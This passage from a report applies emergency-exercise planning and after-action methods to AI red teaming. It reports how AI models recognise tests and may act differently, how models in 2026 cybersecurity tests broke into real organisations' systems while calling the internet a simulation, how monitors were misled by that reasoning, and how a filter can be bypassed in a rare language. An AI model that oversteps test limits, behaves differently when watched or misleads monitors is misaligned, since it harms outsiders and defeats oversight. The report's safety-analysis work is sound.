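4. Work out why that would happen.

In the third stage, analysts consider four ways each action could go wrong. For the leaking feature, the action is the order to switch it off. Nobody might give the order, someone might give the wrong one, it might come too late, or it might last for the wrong length of time.

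The plot comes from the fourth stage. For example, the incident lead might declare the problem over too soon because the company's dashboard shows only its own servers, while one cloud company is still running the feature. The inject would then be a new complaint that arrives an hour after everyone has gone home. Planners who started with "a jailbreak appears online" might never have thought of that ending.

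Mylius suggests that AI companies could share the results of this fourth stage with governments, which could use them in tabletop exercises. The work does not have to be expensive. In a Google pilot study that Mylius cites, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in the company's services. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes a wargame in which two teams applied a security version of STPA to the same AI-enabled surveillance system. The attackers, who had incomplete knowledge of the system, came up with 21 attacks. Twenty were relevant, 11 were attacks the defenders hadn't anticipated, and 10 succeeded at least in part. The defenders also overlooked one hazard on the attackers' list, that the system might become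 uncontrollable.

This is a good argument for having people who didn't design the defenses write some of the scenarios. It is weaker evidence for STPA itself, because both teams used the method.

### Software that delivers injects

Controllers can send every inject by hand, but software can now send many of them. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2026) describes 25 exercises with 743 participants, mostly undergraduates, on the open-source INJECT Exercise Platform. The platform sends an inject at a set time or when a team reaches a milestone, such as blocking an address in a simulated firewall. Quick teams can move ahead, and different decisions can lead to different events. The platform also logs the exact time of each action for evaluators.

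Exercises that used milestones stalled when trainees missed a step that had seemed obvious to the designer, because the milestone stayed off. Designers tended to think about the story and forget to plan for an expected action that never came. A person running the exercise can notice the missed step and improvise, but a fully automated exercise needs a contingency inject for every such point, perhaps released by a timer.

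Generative AI helped with small tasks, such as keeping a character's emails in one voice and finding gaps in the milestones. It couldn't replace the designers' judgment about what an exercise should achieve or how hard it should be. Vykopal and colleagues also warn that a facilitator who follows the software may miss what is happening in the room. Their lessons are based on feedback from trainees and eight instructors, and a company's incident team may behave differently from a class of students.

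AI can also generate events as an exercise unfolds. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a wargame in which an AI model played Russia in an Arctic conflict with NATO. Each turn, it had to produce a single national decision within constraints meant to reflect real strategic limits. An opponent like this can respond to moves that planners didn't foresee. But planners can't write the expected actions in advance, so evaluators have less to compare the players' decisions with.

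### How much realism an exercise needs

Detail helps when players need it to perform the task under test. If the objective is to switch off a feature within two hours, the exercise should use the company's real on-call list, approval rules and control panel, because any of these might fail. An exercise should find faults such as an out-of-date phone number, which an invented phone list would hide. Elaborate attacker backstories add much less. Zacharis and colleagues caution against excessive drama and against giving players so much information that they lose sight of the objectives.

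A fictional case often works better when players come from different organizations or the subject is politically sensitive. If FlowGPT had been a real company's model, officials might have argued about that company's record instead of their own powers. Vykopal and colleagues found that a simulation built around one organization's processes is counterproductive when participants have no common background.

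Organizers can also reuse a fictional scenario and compare the results. RAND ran FlowGPT in three countries, and *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four runs of another invented AI crisis, in which players acted as senior US national security officials. CISA (2024) publishes a tabletop package for defense contractors, with blanks for the organization's name and the date.

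Players may already know the story if an exercise reuses a published scenario. WaterISAC encouraged its members to use CISA's AI scenario in their own exercises, but anyone can read the published version, including its desired outcomes. An organization that borrows it should probably change the key facts and write new outcomes.

Realistic messages also need clear limits, because a convincing email about a data leak could alarm a real customer. HSEEP advises planners to mark documents and messages as part of an exercise. The first inject in Cyber Europe 2026, a two-day European exercise, contained an address book, and the *CE26 Player Guide* told players to limit outside contacts to the people listed in it.

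### When a model recognizes the test

People in an exercise usually know that it is one. This may make them more alert than usual, but it won't repair a broken switch or give them authority they lack. An AI model that recognizes a test, however, may change the behavior the testers want to measure.

Models can often distinguish tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether records of AI conversations and tasks came from tests or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect sorting, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of three leading companies scored higher than its predecessors. These scores are probably an upper limit on how well models recognize tests unprompted, because a model that can answer the question when asked may not otherwise consider it.

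The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, found that three open-weight models acted unsafely less often when their reasoning showed that they suspected a test. For one of them, the rates were 24% with suspicion and 39% without. Overall, however, it found that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation led to more covert behavior. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found little effect when models said they were being tested.

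The same paper reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognize that it was being evaluated.

More realistic scenarios may make models less likely to suspect a test. In *SayDo*, models voiced suspicion in 19% of single-exchange episodes, but in only 6% of those in which they acted step by step and saw the results of their actions. Li and colleagues recommend measuring how easily models recognize a test and reporting this with the results. Red teamers could do this by adding a field for signs of recognition to their record of each attempt.

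The safety rule about marking messages causes a problem if an AI model takes part in the response, for example by sorting customer complaints. The label protects staff, but the model can also use it to recognize that the complaint isn't real. Planners could put the label on the ticket that staff see and leave it out of the text that the model reads, but only if they run the model in a closed test environment that can't contact anyone outside the exercise.

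## Dividing the work between players, controllers and evaluators

A scripted scenario works only if the people responding to it haven't read the script. Others need the script to deliver messages, keep the facts consistent and record what happens. Each participant therefore has a role that limits what they may know, say and do.

### Who knows what

The table below combines role descriptions from HSEEP with more detailed rules from ShakeOut's *Controller/Evaluator (CE) Handbook*. ShakeOut organizes earthquake drills, and its handbook adapts an HSEEP template for health facilities.

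| Role | Job | What the person may know and do |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Responds to the scenario as in real work | Knows the objectives and scope but not the script, and must tell a controller if any of it leaks |
| Facilitator | Leads a discussion-based exercise | Knows the scenario and keeps the discussion on the objectives |
| Controller | Delivers injects and sets the pace | Knows the script and may clarify information but not coach players |
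| Simulator | Plays outsiders, such as journalists or relatives | Follows the script under a controller's supervision |
| Ground truth advisor | Keeps the facts consistent during play | Knows the fixed facts, including those players have yet to discover |
| Safety controller | Watches for real danger | Takes safety reports from anyone and decides with the exercise director whether to pause |
| Lead evaluator | Recruits, assigns and trains the evaluators | Helps plan the exercise from the start |
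| Evaluator | Records performance against the objectives | Knows what players should do but may not tell them or discuss problems with them before the hotwash |

ShakeOut asks players to speak when they take an action, so that evaluators notice it, and to keep a log of anything the evaluators might miss. Both habits would be useful at an AI developer, where an engineer might make an important decision by silently typing a command.

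Controllers sometimes have to withhold an inject until a player takes the action it depends on. Suppose staff investigating the leaking feature from the previous section need usage logs from a cloud company. The simulator who plays that company has the logs ready but sends them only when someone asks. If the logs arrived unprompted, evaluators couldn't tell whether staff would have thought to request them.

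HSEEP allows controllers to prompt players to keep the exercise moving. ShakeOut allows them to suggest a response only when an inject directs them to. This stricter rule is better for an exercise that ends in a rating, because evaluators know in advance when controllers might help and can record whether players needed it.

### Why evaluators join during planning

In HSEEP, the lead evaluator is a full member of the planning team and works out how many evaluators the exercise needs, what expertise they should have and where each will be. The evaluation staff also collect the plans and procedures that the exercise will test.

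An evaluator who arrived on the day without training could record what staff did but would struggle to see what they left out. If the company's plan requires an engineer to call the legal team before contacting a cloud company, only someone who has read the plan will notice that the call never happened. Training therefore covers the plans as well as the scenario, the evaluation forms, and how to observe and analyze what happens. The lead evaluator meets everyone again just before play begins to confirm their assignments.

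Evaluators stay out of play partly because they can't take good notes while doing another job. An evaluator who helped with the response would also change the performance and have a personal interest in its rating. ShakeOut tells evaluators to stay close to the people making decisions but avoid personal conversations with them.

HSEEP also calls for evaluators to observe without attributing what they see to individuals, so that players can make mistakes without fear of blame. This is difficult in a small company. If only one engineer was on call, everyone will know who missed the first complaint, even if the report names no one.

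### When one person does two jobs

HSEEP allows one person to hold more than one role. The head of the planning team often serves as lead controller, and the controller in charge of the simulation cell may also manage the master scenario events list. When resources are limited, members of the planning team can also be players, as long as they don't reveal sensitive information.

One person can also be both controller and evaluator if there aren't enough controllers for every site. HSEEP treats this as a way to cope with limited resources, but it can make the controller's mistakes harder to catch. If a player misunderstands a controller's confusing message, a separate evaluator might blame the message, but a controller who is also the evaluator would have to notice their own mistake.

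A small AI developer could reduce the problem by bringing in one outside evaluator for the most important task and having controllers record simple facts, such as clock times, for the other tasks. It shouldn't ask the head of the incident team to evaluate that team's response, even if nobody else knows the procedures as well. That person could help write the evaluation guide instead.

### Building and filling in the evaluation guide

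The capability targets and critical tasks in the exercise evaluation guide (EEG) come from the planning work described earlier. HSEEP's *Exercise Evaluation Guide* (2013) has four columns: the target, its critical tasks, the evaluator's notes and a rating for the target. An overall rating for the capability appears at the bottom.

Here is how an evaluator might fill in the notes for the leaking feature. The target, invented for this example, is to switch the feature off on all four cloud services within two hours of a confirmed report.

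| Critical task | Observation notes |
|---|---|
| Confirm the report | First complaint arrived at 10:20. Engineer took it for a customer's mistake. Second customer phoned at 10:36. Engineer reproduced the leak at 10:44. |
| Get approval | Engineer called the duty manager at 10:50 and got no answer. Deputy gave approval at 11:25. The plan doesn't say how long to wait before calling the deputy. |
| Switch off the feature | Three services off at 12:05. Fourth off at 12:38, after the cloud company asked for a signed request. |
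| Check that it is off | Engineer looked at the company's dashboard but didn't try the prompt on the fourth service. |

The notes give actual times because ShakeOut has evaluators record how long players took, as well as whether they met the target. Here they took one hour and 54 minutes, so they met the target by six minutes. The notes should also cover important decisions, requests for help and the plans players used.

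Evaluators can record an obvious cause, such as the missing rule about when to call the deputy. They can't recommend a fix under ShakeOut's rules, because officials decide later which problems need action. An evaluator who wrote "wait ten minutes, then call the deputy" would be choosing a solution before anyone had looked at the other evidence.

### The four-level rating

The evaluator then has to use these notes to choose one of the four ratings in ShakeOut's handbook. P means players had no difficulty, S means they had some difficulty, M means they had major difficulty, and U means they couldn't do what the target required.

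The scale is still in use, although the main text of the 2020 HSEEP doctrine doesn't include it. Under that text, evaluators determine whether players performed the critical tasks and met the targets, and record strengths and areas for improvement. The ratings appear instead on the forms in FEMA's *After-Action Report/Improvement Plan* (2017) and HSEEP's *Session 23 Handout Exercise Evaluation Guide Template EEG* (2023). *Exercise Evaluation Guide Template* (2026), from the Transportation Research Board (TRB), a US research body, has the same four levels but leaves space to rate each critical task separately.

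In the invented case, one evaluator might choose S for the whole target because staff switched off the feature in time. Another might choose M because staff missed the first complaint and acted only after a contingency inject. Rating each task separately would show that both thought approval went badly and disagreed mainly about the first complaint.

The letters make exercises easy to compare, but they lose a lot of detail. A team that finished in 30 minutes and one that finished with six minutes to spare could get the same rating. A company that wants to track its progress should keep the times as well.

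### Measuring a system by watching individuals

Ratings are useful only if they reflect how the organization performs. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* (Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger, 2014) describes four factors that affect whether they do. Savoia and colleagues drew on more than 70 public health exercises they had designed and evaluated, about 90 after-action reports, interviews with 31 evaluators and a meeting of 61 practitioners.

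An emergency agency may measure its preparedness to show its funders that it is ready, which requires standard measures that allow comparison with other agencies. Or it may want to find its own weaknesses, which requires detailed notes on its particular plans. The same evaluation form rarely serves both purposes well. An AI developer has a similar choice between a success rate that regulators can compare across models and a detailed account of one failure that engineers can use to fix it.

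The practitioners agreed that when senior leaders are absent, other players make different decisions or make them at the wrong level. In the invented case, a deputy standing in for an absent executive might approve a shutdown that the executive would have refused. The practitioners also wanted a plausible scenario, clear objectives and enough trained evaluators from outside the organization.

The third part of the framework is the unit of measurement. Evaluators usually watch individuals, but the objectives concern an organization or a whole system. An engineer's slow response on one Saturday could reflect poor training, a confusing alert or tiredness, and only some of these are facts about the company. AI red teamers face the same problem when they draw conclusions about a model from single outputs.

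Finally, the evaluation form has to be reliable, valid and practical. A reliable form gives the same result under the same conditions, and a valid one leads to accurate conclusions. Savoia and colleagues recommend combining checklists, rating scales and open questions. Evaluators use their forms to record whether players did a task, how well they did it on a scale such as 1 to 10, and why any task went wrong. Unlike ShakeOut's guide, these forms also have room for recommendations.

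The framework mainly lists ways measurement can go wrong. The researchers based it largely on their own exercises and didn't test whether good performance in an exercise predicts good performance in an emergency. They also found that agencies rarely use the same measures and hesitate to share results for fear of criticism, which makes it hard to check how reliable any form is.

### Who judges an AI red team's results

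In AI red teaming, one person often acts as both controller and evaluator. A tester writes a prompt, sends it to the model and decides how harmful the output is. In the campaigns that Ahmad and colleagues describe, testers rate the severity of their own findings. This is efficient because the tester knows what the prompt was meant to achieve. But a tester who hopes for a prize or a published finding has a reason to count a doubtful output as a success.

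A developer that judges its own model has the opposite incentive. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Claude models under test had gained access to real organizations' systems. The company blamed the test setup more than the models' behavior, judging the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also named two alignment problems.

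In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had relied too much on what its models wrote about their own beliefs. The models' reasoning repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation, and the first review largely accepted this. To its credit, Anthropic published a revision that made its models look worse, but an outside evaluator might have questioned the first account sooner. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR, an AI evaluation organization, access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

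AI models can also serve as judges, and the same assessment shows how their role affects their judgment. During one incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly said that its environment was simulated. Researchers then showed other copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, without the history of the task. These copies were much more likely to think the evidence came from a real system.

A separate judge can still be misled if it relies on the attacker's explanation. Automated monitors that Anthropic tested would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Emergency evaluators partly guard against this by recording what players do before discussing it with them. An AI red team could similarly have judges rate the model's actions before reading its reasoning.

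### Measuring agreement between evaluators

If two evaluators rate the same outputs independently, organizers can measure how often they agree. A simple percentage can mislead, because two people who rated at random would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

> k = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of outputs on which the evaluators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each evaluator uses each rating. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

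Suppose two evaluators rate 50 outputs from a chatbot. They agree that 20 are harmful and 20 are harmless. They disagree on the other 10, with each evaluator calling five of them harmful. Their observed agreement is therefore pₒ = 40/50 = 0.8.

Each evaluator has called 25 outputs harmful, or half the total. By chance, both would say "harmful" 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the time and "harmless" another 0.25 of the time, so pₑ = 0.5. This gives:

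> k = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

The evaluators achieved 60% of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. This estimate is rough because it is based on only 50 outputs, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 80%. The 10 outputs they disagreed on are probably more useful than the estimate. The organizers could discuss them with both evaluators, clarify the definition of harm and test the revised definition on new outputs.

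Kappa matters most when harmful outputs are rare, as they often are when a model has good safeguards. Suppose two evaluators rate the same 100 outputs and each calls five harmful, but only two of these are the same. They agree on 94 outputs, but chance alone would give 90.5% agreement (0.05² + 0.95²), so kappa is only about 0.37. Readers who saw only the 94% figure would not know that the evaluators disagreed about six of the eight outputs that either of them considered harmful.

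Figures from real red teaming can have the same problem. Anthropic checked whether several automated safeguards would have caught its three main incidents. The filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the filters on Anthropic's autonomous products would have blocked two. The two sets of filters agree on 67% of the incidents, but their kappa is 0, because a filter that blocks everything agrees with any other filter only as often as chance predicts. Three incidents are far too few to rank the safeguards. A comparison would also need harmless transcripts, to show how often each safeguard raises a false alarm.

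High agreement doesn't prove that the ratings are right, since two evaluators can share a mistake. This is a particular risk when both are copies of one model or both work for the developer. Red teams should therefore give evaluators some outputs that outside specialists have already rated.

### When a test reaches the real world

Emergency planners also need someone to protect people from the exercise itself. A full-scale exercise might involve vehicles, smoke or armed police, so HSEEP calls for a safety controller whenever the activities could be dangerous. In 2026, AI developers learned that tests run entirely on computers can be dangerous too.

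Anthropic's September assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model was asked to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional setting and told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

The same outside firm built all four tests, and Anthropic's July report identifies it as Irregular, a security company. Gold reports in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that a Meta spokesperson also blamed a configuration error by Irregular for one of Meta's models entering another company's systems. Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Google's Gemini models entered three companies' systems in May during another Irregular test.

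The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different problem because it deliberately gave its test agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, some aimed at real people. AISI found no resulting harm, partly because a member of the public recognized one attempt and refused to cooperate.

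Emergency exercises have safeguards that correspond closely to what was missing.

| Safeguard in an emergency exercise | What happened in the AI tests |
|---|---|
| A written agreement sets the limits of play | Anthropic's instructions didn't say which systems were in scope, and AISI hadn't told its agents to leave real people alone |
| Staff check the site and communications before the start | Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the open internet connection |
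| A ground truth advisor keeps the facts consistent | Claude's instructions wrongly said there was no internet access, and one fictional company shared its name with a real website |
| A safety controller watches play and can pause it | No live monitor stopped Anthropic's runs, and AISI had none designed for its test |
| Players have a phrase for reporting a real emergency | One Claude model entered outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |

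Checking that the test environments were isolated before the exercises started would probably have prevented the Anthropic incidents. The company concludes that they wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But each organization needs to know who is responsible for the check. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, so a named safety controller with authority over both companies' staff would have been useful.

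Live monitoring could have limited the damage even after the check failed. Anthropic's runs each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, which was ample time to notice a problem and stop. At AISI, nobody was watching the test closely enough to know it should be stopped until general security monitoring raised an alert on July 28, three days after the behavior began. Staff then ended every run within an hour.

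Written limits are less dependable. When researchers replayed parts of the incident involving Claude Opus 4.7 and added clues that the attack was unauthorized, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 was harder to stop. In Anthropic's simulated copy of its task, where the only solution lay outside the stated scope, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The models may behave differently outside a simulation, but a developer shouldn't rely on the player to enforce the rules.

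The usual label, "This is an exercise," protects outsiders in an emergency exercise but can make matters worse in AI red teaming. Anthropic's instructions told only the models that everything was simulated, and the outsiders the models reached received no warning. Anthropic now recommends giving limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," instead of making claims about the environment that may turn out to be false.

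Its new rules for outside testers also require isolation by default, a check before every evaluation, and a live monitor that alerts a person and ends the exercise if a model goes out of bounds. Testers must confirm that the task has a solution, because models are more likely to look outside the exercise when it doesn't. Faulty instructions caused a similar problem in AISI's own test, sometimes leading an agent to conclude that it couldn't succeed without breaking the limits.

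Some of these rules would not have helped in OpenAI's case. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), an OpenAI agent reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw, so a routine check of the settings would probably have found nothing wrong. Anthropic now asks testers to have the model try to escape before the real evaluation begins, under close supervision and ideally inside a second closed environment. A model that fails to escape in this rehearsal might still succeed on a later run.

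Planners also need to decide who will warn outsiders if something goes wrong. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on July 24 and contacted the affected organizations on July 27. The two it reached hadn't noticed anything. Google learned about the May incidents in late July and decided they didn't require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Organizers usually announce an emergency exercise in a public place beforehand. A red team can't warn everyone on the internet, but it can name the person who will call the victims and set a deadline for the call.

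## Turning observations into an after-action report

When an exercise ends, the evaluators have notes, clock times and perhaps ratings, but each evaluator has seen only part of what happened. The after-action report combines their evidence into one account of what players did, how this compared with the objectives, and why. Players often start explaining what went wrong within minutes, so evaluators need to establish the facts before they settle on a cause.

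### The hotwash and the debrief

In the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)*, the players speak first, in a hotwash led by an experienced facilitator. They discuss how the exercise went, clarify what they did and fill in feedback forms. The controllers, facilitators and evaluators then hold their own debrief, in which each describes the part of the exercise they watched. A controller might mention that the simulation cell sent a message ten minutes late, which the players couldn't have known.

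An engineer may not want to criticize a delayed shutdown in front of the executive who delayed it. *Quality Assessment of After Action Reports* (Patel, 2019), a study for the US National Academies, warns that staff may hold back in sessions with their leaders. Some agencies ask leaders to collect and present their staff's views, but this may not solve the problem.

A hotwash can also miss the main cause of a problem. *Getting the most from after action reviews to improve global health security* (Stoto, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2008 salmonella outbreak in Alamosa County, Colorado. Laboratory tests quickly identified the bacterium, but officials took almost two weeks to trace it to the city's water supply. Their hotwash didn't address the causes of this delay.

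Later, the responders met again for a facilitated lookback, a discussion where a neutral facilitator asks about past decisions without assigning fault. This time they identified poor communication between health officials and the agency responsible for drinking water. The lessons shifted from fixing infrastructure to improving relationships and sharing decisions.

The early meeting is still useful because people forget details. For real emergencies, the World Health Organization (WHO) recommends holding the full review within three months.

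### From a late alert to its cause

Suppose Central City, the fictional city in HSEEP's example, misses its 15-minute target for warning the public about a chemical spill. An evaluator writes, "The alert went out late." This is true, but the city can't work out from it what to fix.

The evaluators begin with data synthesis, gathering the evidence from every source and checking how well it supports each possible problem. For example, the duty officer said at the hotwash that the message took too long to write, and an evaluator noted trouble logging in.

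In the next step, event reconstruction, the evaluators build a single timeline of who did what, when, where and how. They examine the reasons later.

| Time | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | A dispatcher takes the first report of the spill | Call log |
| 9:04 | The duty officer starts writing the alert | Evaluator's notes |
| 9:10 | The officer finishes the alert but can't log in to send it | Evaluator's notes, system log |
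| 9:21 | The help desk unlocks the officer's account | Help desk record |
| 9:23 | The officer sends the alert | System log |

The alert took 23 minutes. The officer's explanation was sincere, but the locked account caused more of the delay than writing the alert did. If the officer had written it instantly, the alert would still have taken 17 minutes and missed the target. Without the login problem, it would have taken 12 minutes.

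Root cause analysis then looks for the most basic reason for the problem. Stoto and colleagues describe a common technique, which is to ask "why" up to five times:

1. Why was the alert late? The officer couldn't log in for 11 minutes.
2. Why not? The system had locked the account.
3. Why? It locks any account that nobody has used for 90 days.
4. Why had nobody used it? Duty officers log in only during emergencies, and a supervisor runs the monthly test from another account.
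5. Why does the test involve only that account? The city designed it to check the software and overlooked the officers' access.

If the evaluators had stopped after the second question, they might have blamed the officer or the help desk, and the next officer could have had the same problem. The fifth answer led them to a procedure that the city can change.

Evaluators can also use trend analysis, which compares findings over time. If staff couldn't log in to other systems in two earlier exercises, the city probably has a wider problem with emergency accounts.

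HSEEP recommends that each observation in the report state the issue, briefly explain the analysis and describe the impact. The late alert might become:

> The city sent the public alert 23 minutes after the first report, missing its 15-minute target. A locked account held up the alert for 11 of those minutes. The monthly test uses only a supervisor's account, so nobody noticed that duty officers had lost access. In a real spill, residents would have had eight fewer minutes to take shelter than the city intends.

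An AI developer could have the same problem if an engineer's permission to switch off a model expires between emergencies.

### How certain a cause can be

Asking "why" five times produces a neat chain, but different questions can lead to a different cause. In Central City, someone might ask why the officer waited for the help desk instead of asking a colleague to send the alert.

Real emergencies are harder to explain because they happen only once. Stoto and colleagues compare the responses to two Ebola patients in the United States in 2014. In Dallas, a hospital sent the first patient home, and the full public health response didn't begin until four days later. Two nurses caught the virus in the meantime. In New York, the response began within hours. The researchers attribute part of the difference to preparation, since New York's health department had rehearsed with the city's hospitals.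 But they acknowledge that the cases aren't directly comparable, because the New York patient was a doctor trained to watch for symptoms and report them.

AI developers can sometimes test an explanation by rerunning the event, as Anthropic did when it replayed part of a 2026 incident with added clues that the attack was unauthorized. A replay gives stronger evidence about a cause than any hotwash could, but it tests only the model's behavior. Anthropic can't replay the misunderstanding with its contractor that left the internet connection open.

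Reviewers often look for causes in too few areas. *Experience feedback committees*, a study of hospital departments, examined 91 analyses of adverse events and other incidents. About 84% included a search for causes, but only 23% covered all seven areas that the hospitals' method required.

### The draft and the after-action meeting

An HSEEP report generally contains an overview of the exercise, an analysis of each capability and a list of corrective actions. It covers strengths as well as problems. The evaluation team sends a draft to the exercise director, who passes it to the participating organizations. Senior leaders or their representatives review the observations.

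Participants then hold an after-action meeting to agree on the findings and on who will fix each problem by when. They can correct factual errors, but they may also soften criticism, particularly if the leaders reviewing the draft made the decisions being criticized. The lead evaluator could guard against this by recording every change to the findings after the first draft and the reason for it.

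### How good the reports are

*Use of After Action Reports (AARs) to Promote Organizational and Systems Learning* (Savoia et al., 2012) reviewed 91 reports on real emergencies, 55 on the H1N1 influenza pandemic and 36 on hurricanes. It identified 179 statements about problems in running emergency operations centers. The most common problems were confusion over roles and responsibilities (23%), poor use of the standard command system (17%), and trouble producing situation reports (14%).

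Many reports lacked specific examples and root-cause analysis. Some recommendations were too vague to act on, such as one agency's call for a "robust" communication plan that it didn't describe. More than 90% of the hurricane reports had no observations about warning the public. It seems unlikely that the warnings went perfectly, so if a report doesn't mention a problem, that is weak evidence that the problem didn't occur.

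The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) later commissioned a tool for judging how rigorous a review is. ECDC's *Best practice recommendations for conducting after-action reviews to enhance public health preparedness* (2018) sets out the tool's 11 items, each worth up to two points, for a maximum of 22. The right-hand column below gives the average scores from Patel's study of 38 American reports, which used this tool.

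| Item | What the assessor looks for | Average (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prolonged engagement | Reviewers spent enough time with the people and records | 0.47 |
| Use of theory | They followed a stated framework | 1.63 |
| Data selection | They explained their choice of people and evidence | 0.13 |
| Information sampling | They gathered a wide range of views | 0.42 |
| Multiple data sources | They used several kinds of evidence | 0.68 |
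| Triangulation | They compared sources with one another | 0.42 |
| Negative case analysis | They looked for evidence against their findings | 0.00 |
| Peer debriefing | Other investigators reviewed the findings | 0.13 |
| Respondent validation | Participants checked the findings | 0.00 |
| Audit trail | Reviewers fully described their methods | 0.26 |
| Depth and insight | They identified root causes | 1.05 |

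The reports' average total score was 5.18. Reports on real events averaged 6.61, and reports on exercises averaged only 3. These scores may overstate the reports' quality, because a report could earn full marks for theory by mentioning a capability framework, and most that did so had copied the wording from HSEEP's template.

Davies, Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Reporting of After Action Reviews of Public Health Emergencies to Strengthen Preparedness*, applied the tool to 22 reviews of real emergencies. Scores ranged from 2 to 17 and averaged about 8.6. A review of flooding in England scored highest.

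A report can score low even if the review behind it was sound. Its writers may have left out their methods because their readers mainly want to know what to fix. ECDC also designed the tool for real emergencies and excluded exercises from its report, so the tool may suit exercises less well.

The scores depend on the assessor too. Both studies appear to have rated the same official report on the 2013 Boston Marathon bombings. Davies and colleagues gave it 9 points and Patel gave it 12, mainly because Patel awarded full marks for theory and peer review, while Davies's team awarded none. Neither study calculated agreement between assessors.

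More rigorous reports would take more time. In a 2026 Federal Register notice, FEMA estimated that agencies spend 14,458 hours a year on its exercise forms, at a cost of about $1.28 million, or roughly $2,700 per response. The average response takes 31 hours, but the notice doesn't separate after-action reports from the other forms, so this isn't an estimate of how long a report takes.

### AI documents compared with this standard

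RAND publishes after-action reports on its "Day After AGI" exercises, which concern crises caused by artificial general intelligence (AGI) or other advanced AI. Smith and colleagues describe four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario in 2025. Players learn that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, but are not told who was responsible. In the second turn, they learn that AI agents outside human control carried it out.

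The players' responses depended on whom they blamed. They considered an attack by China an act of war, but thought they would need China's help to respond to a rogue AI. They couldn't easily prepare for both, so they wanted the government to be able to identify an attacker faster. The scenario made this finding likely because it withheld the attacker's identity.

Smith and colleagues explain how they chose participants, often say how many groups raised a point, and report disagreements, such as whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines. Many of the public health reports lacked this detail. But 33 of Smith and colleagues' 50 participants were analysts rather than current or former officials, and their report doesn't describe players checking the findings.

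*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises with 119 participants. The scenario involves the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, and participants gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning.

The table compares these reports with the jailbreak tests in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 system card and the company's September 2026 assessment of its cybersecurity incidents, both discussed earlier.

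| Document | Objectives | Evidence | Causes | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | Research questions about the judgments, capabilities and plans a crisis requires | Notes from four runs | A few, such as the government's reliance on private AI expertise | Capabilities and plans to develop, without owners or deadlines |
| Viral Uplift, published summary | How the US should prepare for and respond to advanced AI | Ten exercises | Disputed judgments that shaped players' choices | Capabilities and plans to develop |
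| Fable 5 jailbreak tests | Measure how hard the filters are to get past | Attempts, hours and success rates | Success rates alone can't explain why a jailbreak worked | A promise to update defenses if a broad jailbreak becomes public |
| Anthropic's incident assessment | None set in advance, because the incidents were unplanned | Transcripts and replays | An open connection, a misunderstanding and the models' reasoning | New rules for outside testers |

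RAND's reports contain little root cause analysis, partly because RAND ran the exercises to find out which plans the government would need, whereas HSEEP's analysis starts when players fail to do something a plan requires. Smith and colleagues propose running the scenario again with some of the missing capabilities supplied, which would help show whether those capabilities make a difference.

Anthropic's incident assessment is the closest of the four documents to an after-action report. This fits Patel's finding that agencies write better reports on real events than on exercises, although four documents are too few to show a pattern.

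Developers could apply the same analysis to a planned red teaming campaign. Suppose testers get past a filter by writing in a rare language. The technical cause might be that engineers never trained the filter on that language. Asking "why" again might reveal that an earlier red team had reported the weakness, but to a group that doesn't build filters. Developers couldn't find this second cause from a success rate, and retraining the filter wouldn't fix it.

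### Candor and publication

People speak more openly when they don't expect punishment. Stoto and colleagues cite a study of pilots' near-miss reports, which found that pilots were less likely to consider what they could have done differently if they expected to be held accountable. HSEEP therefore asks evaluators not to attribute observations to individuals. It also has organizers send the final report to planners, participants and other interested parties as appropriate, but not necessarily to the public.

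Organizations have other reasons for secrecy. Stoto and colleagues list legal liability, political reactions and national security among the barriers to these reviews. A written finding that managers knew about a fault could help someone sue the company. In AI red teaming, a full description of a jailbreak could also serve as instructions for using it.

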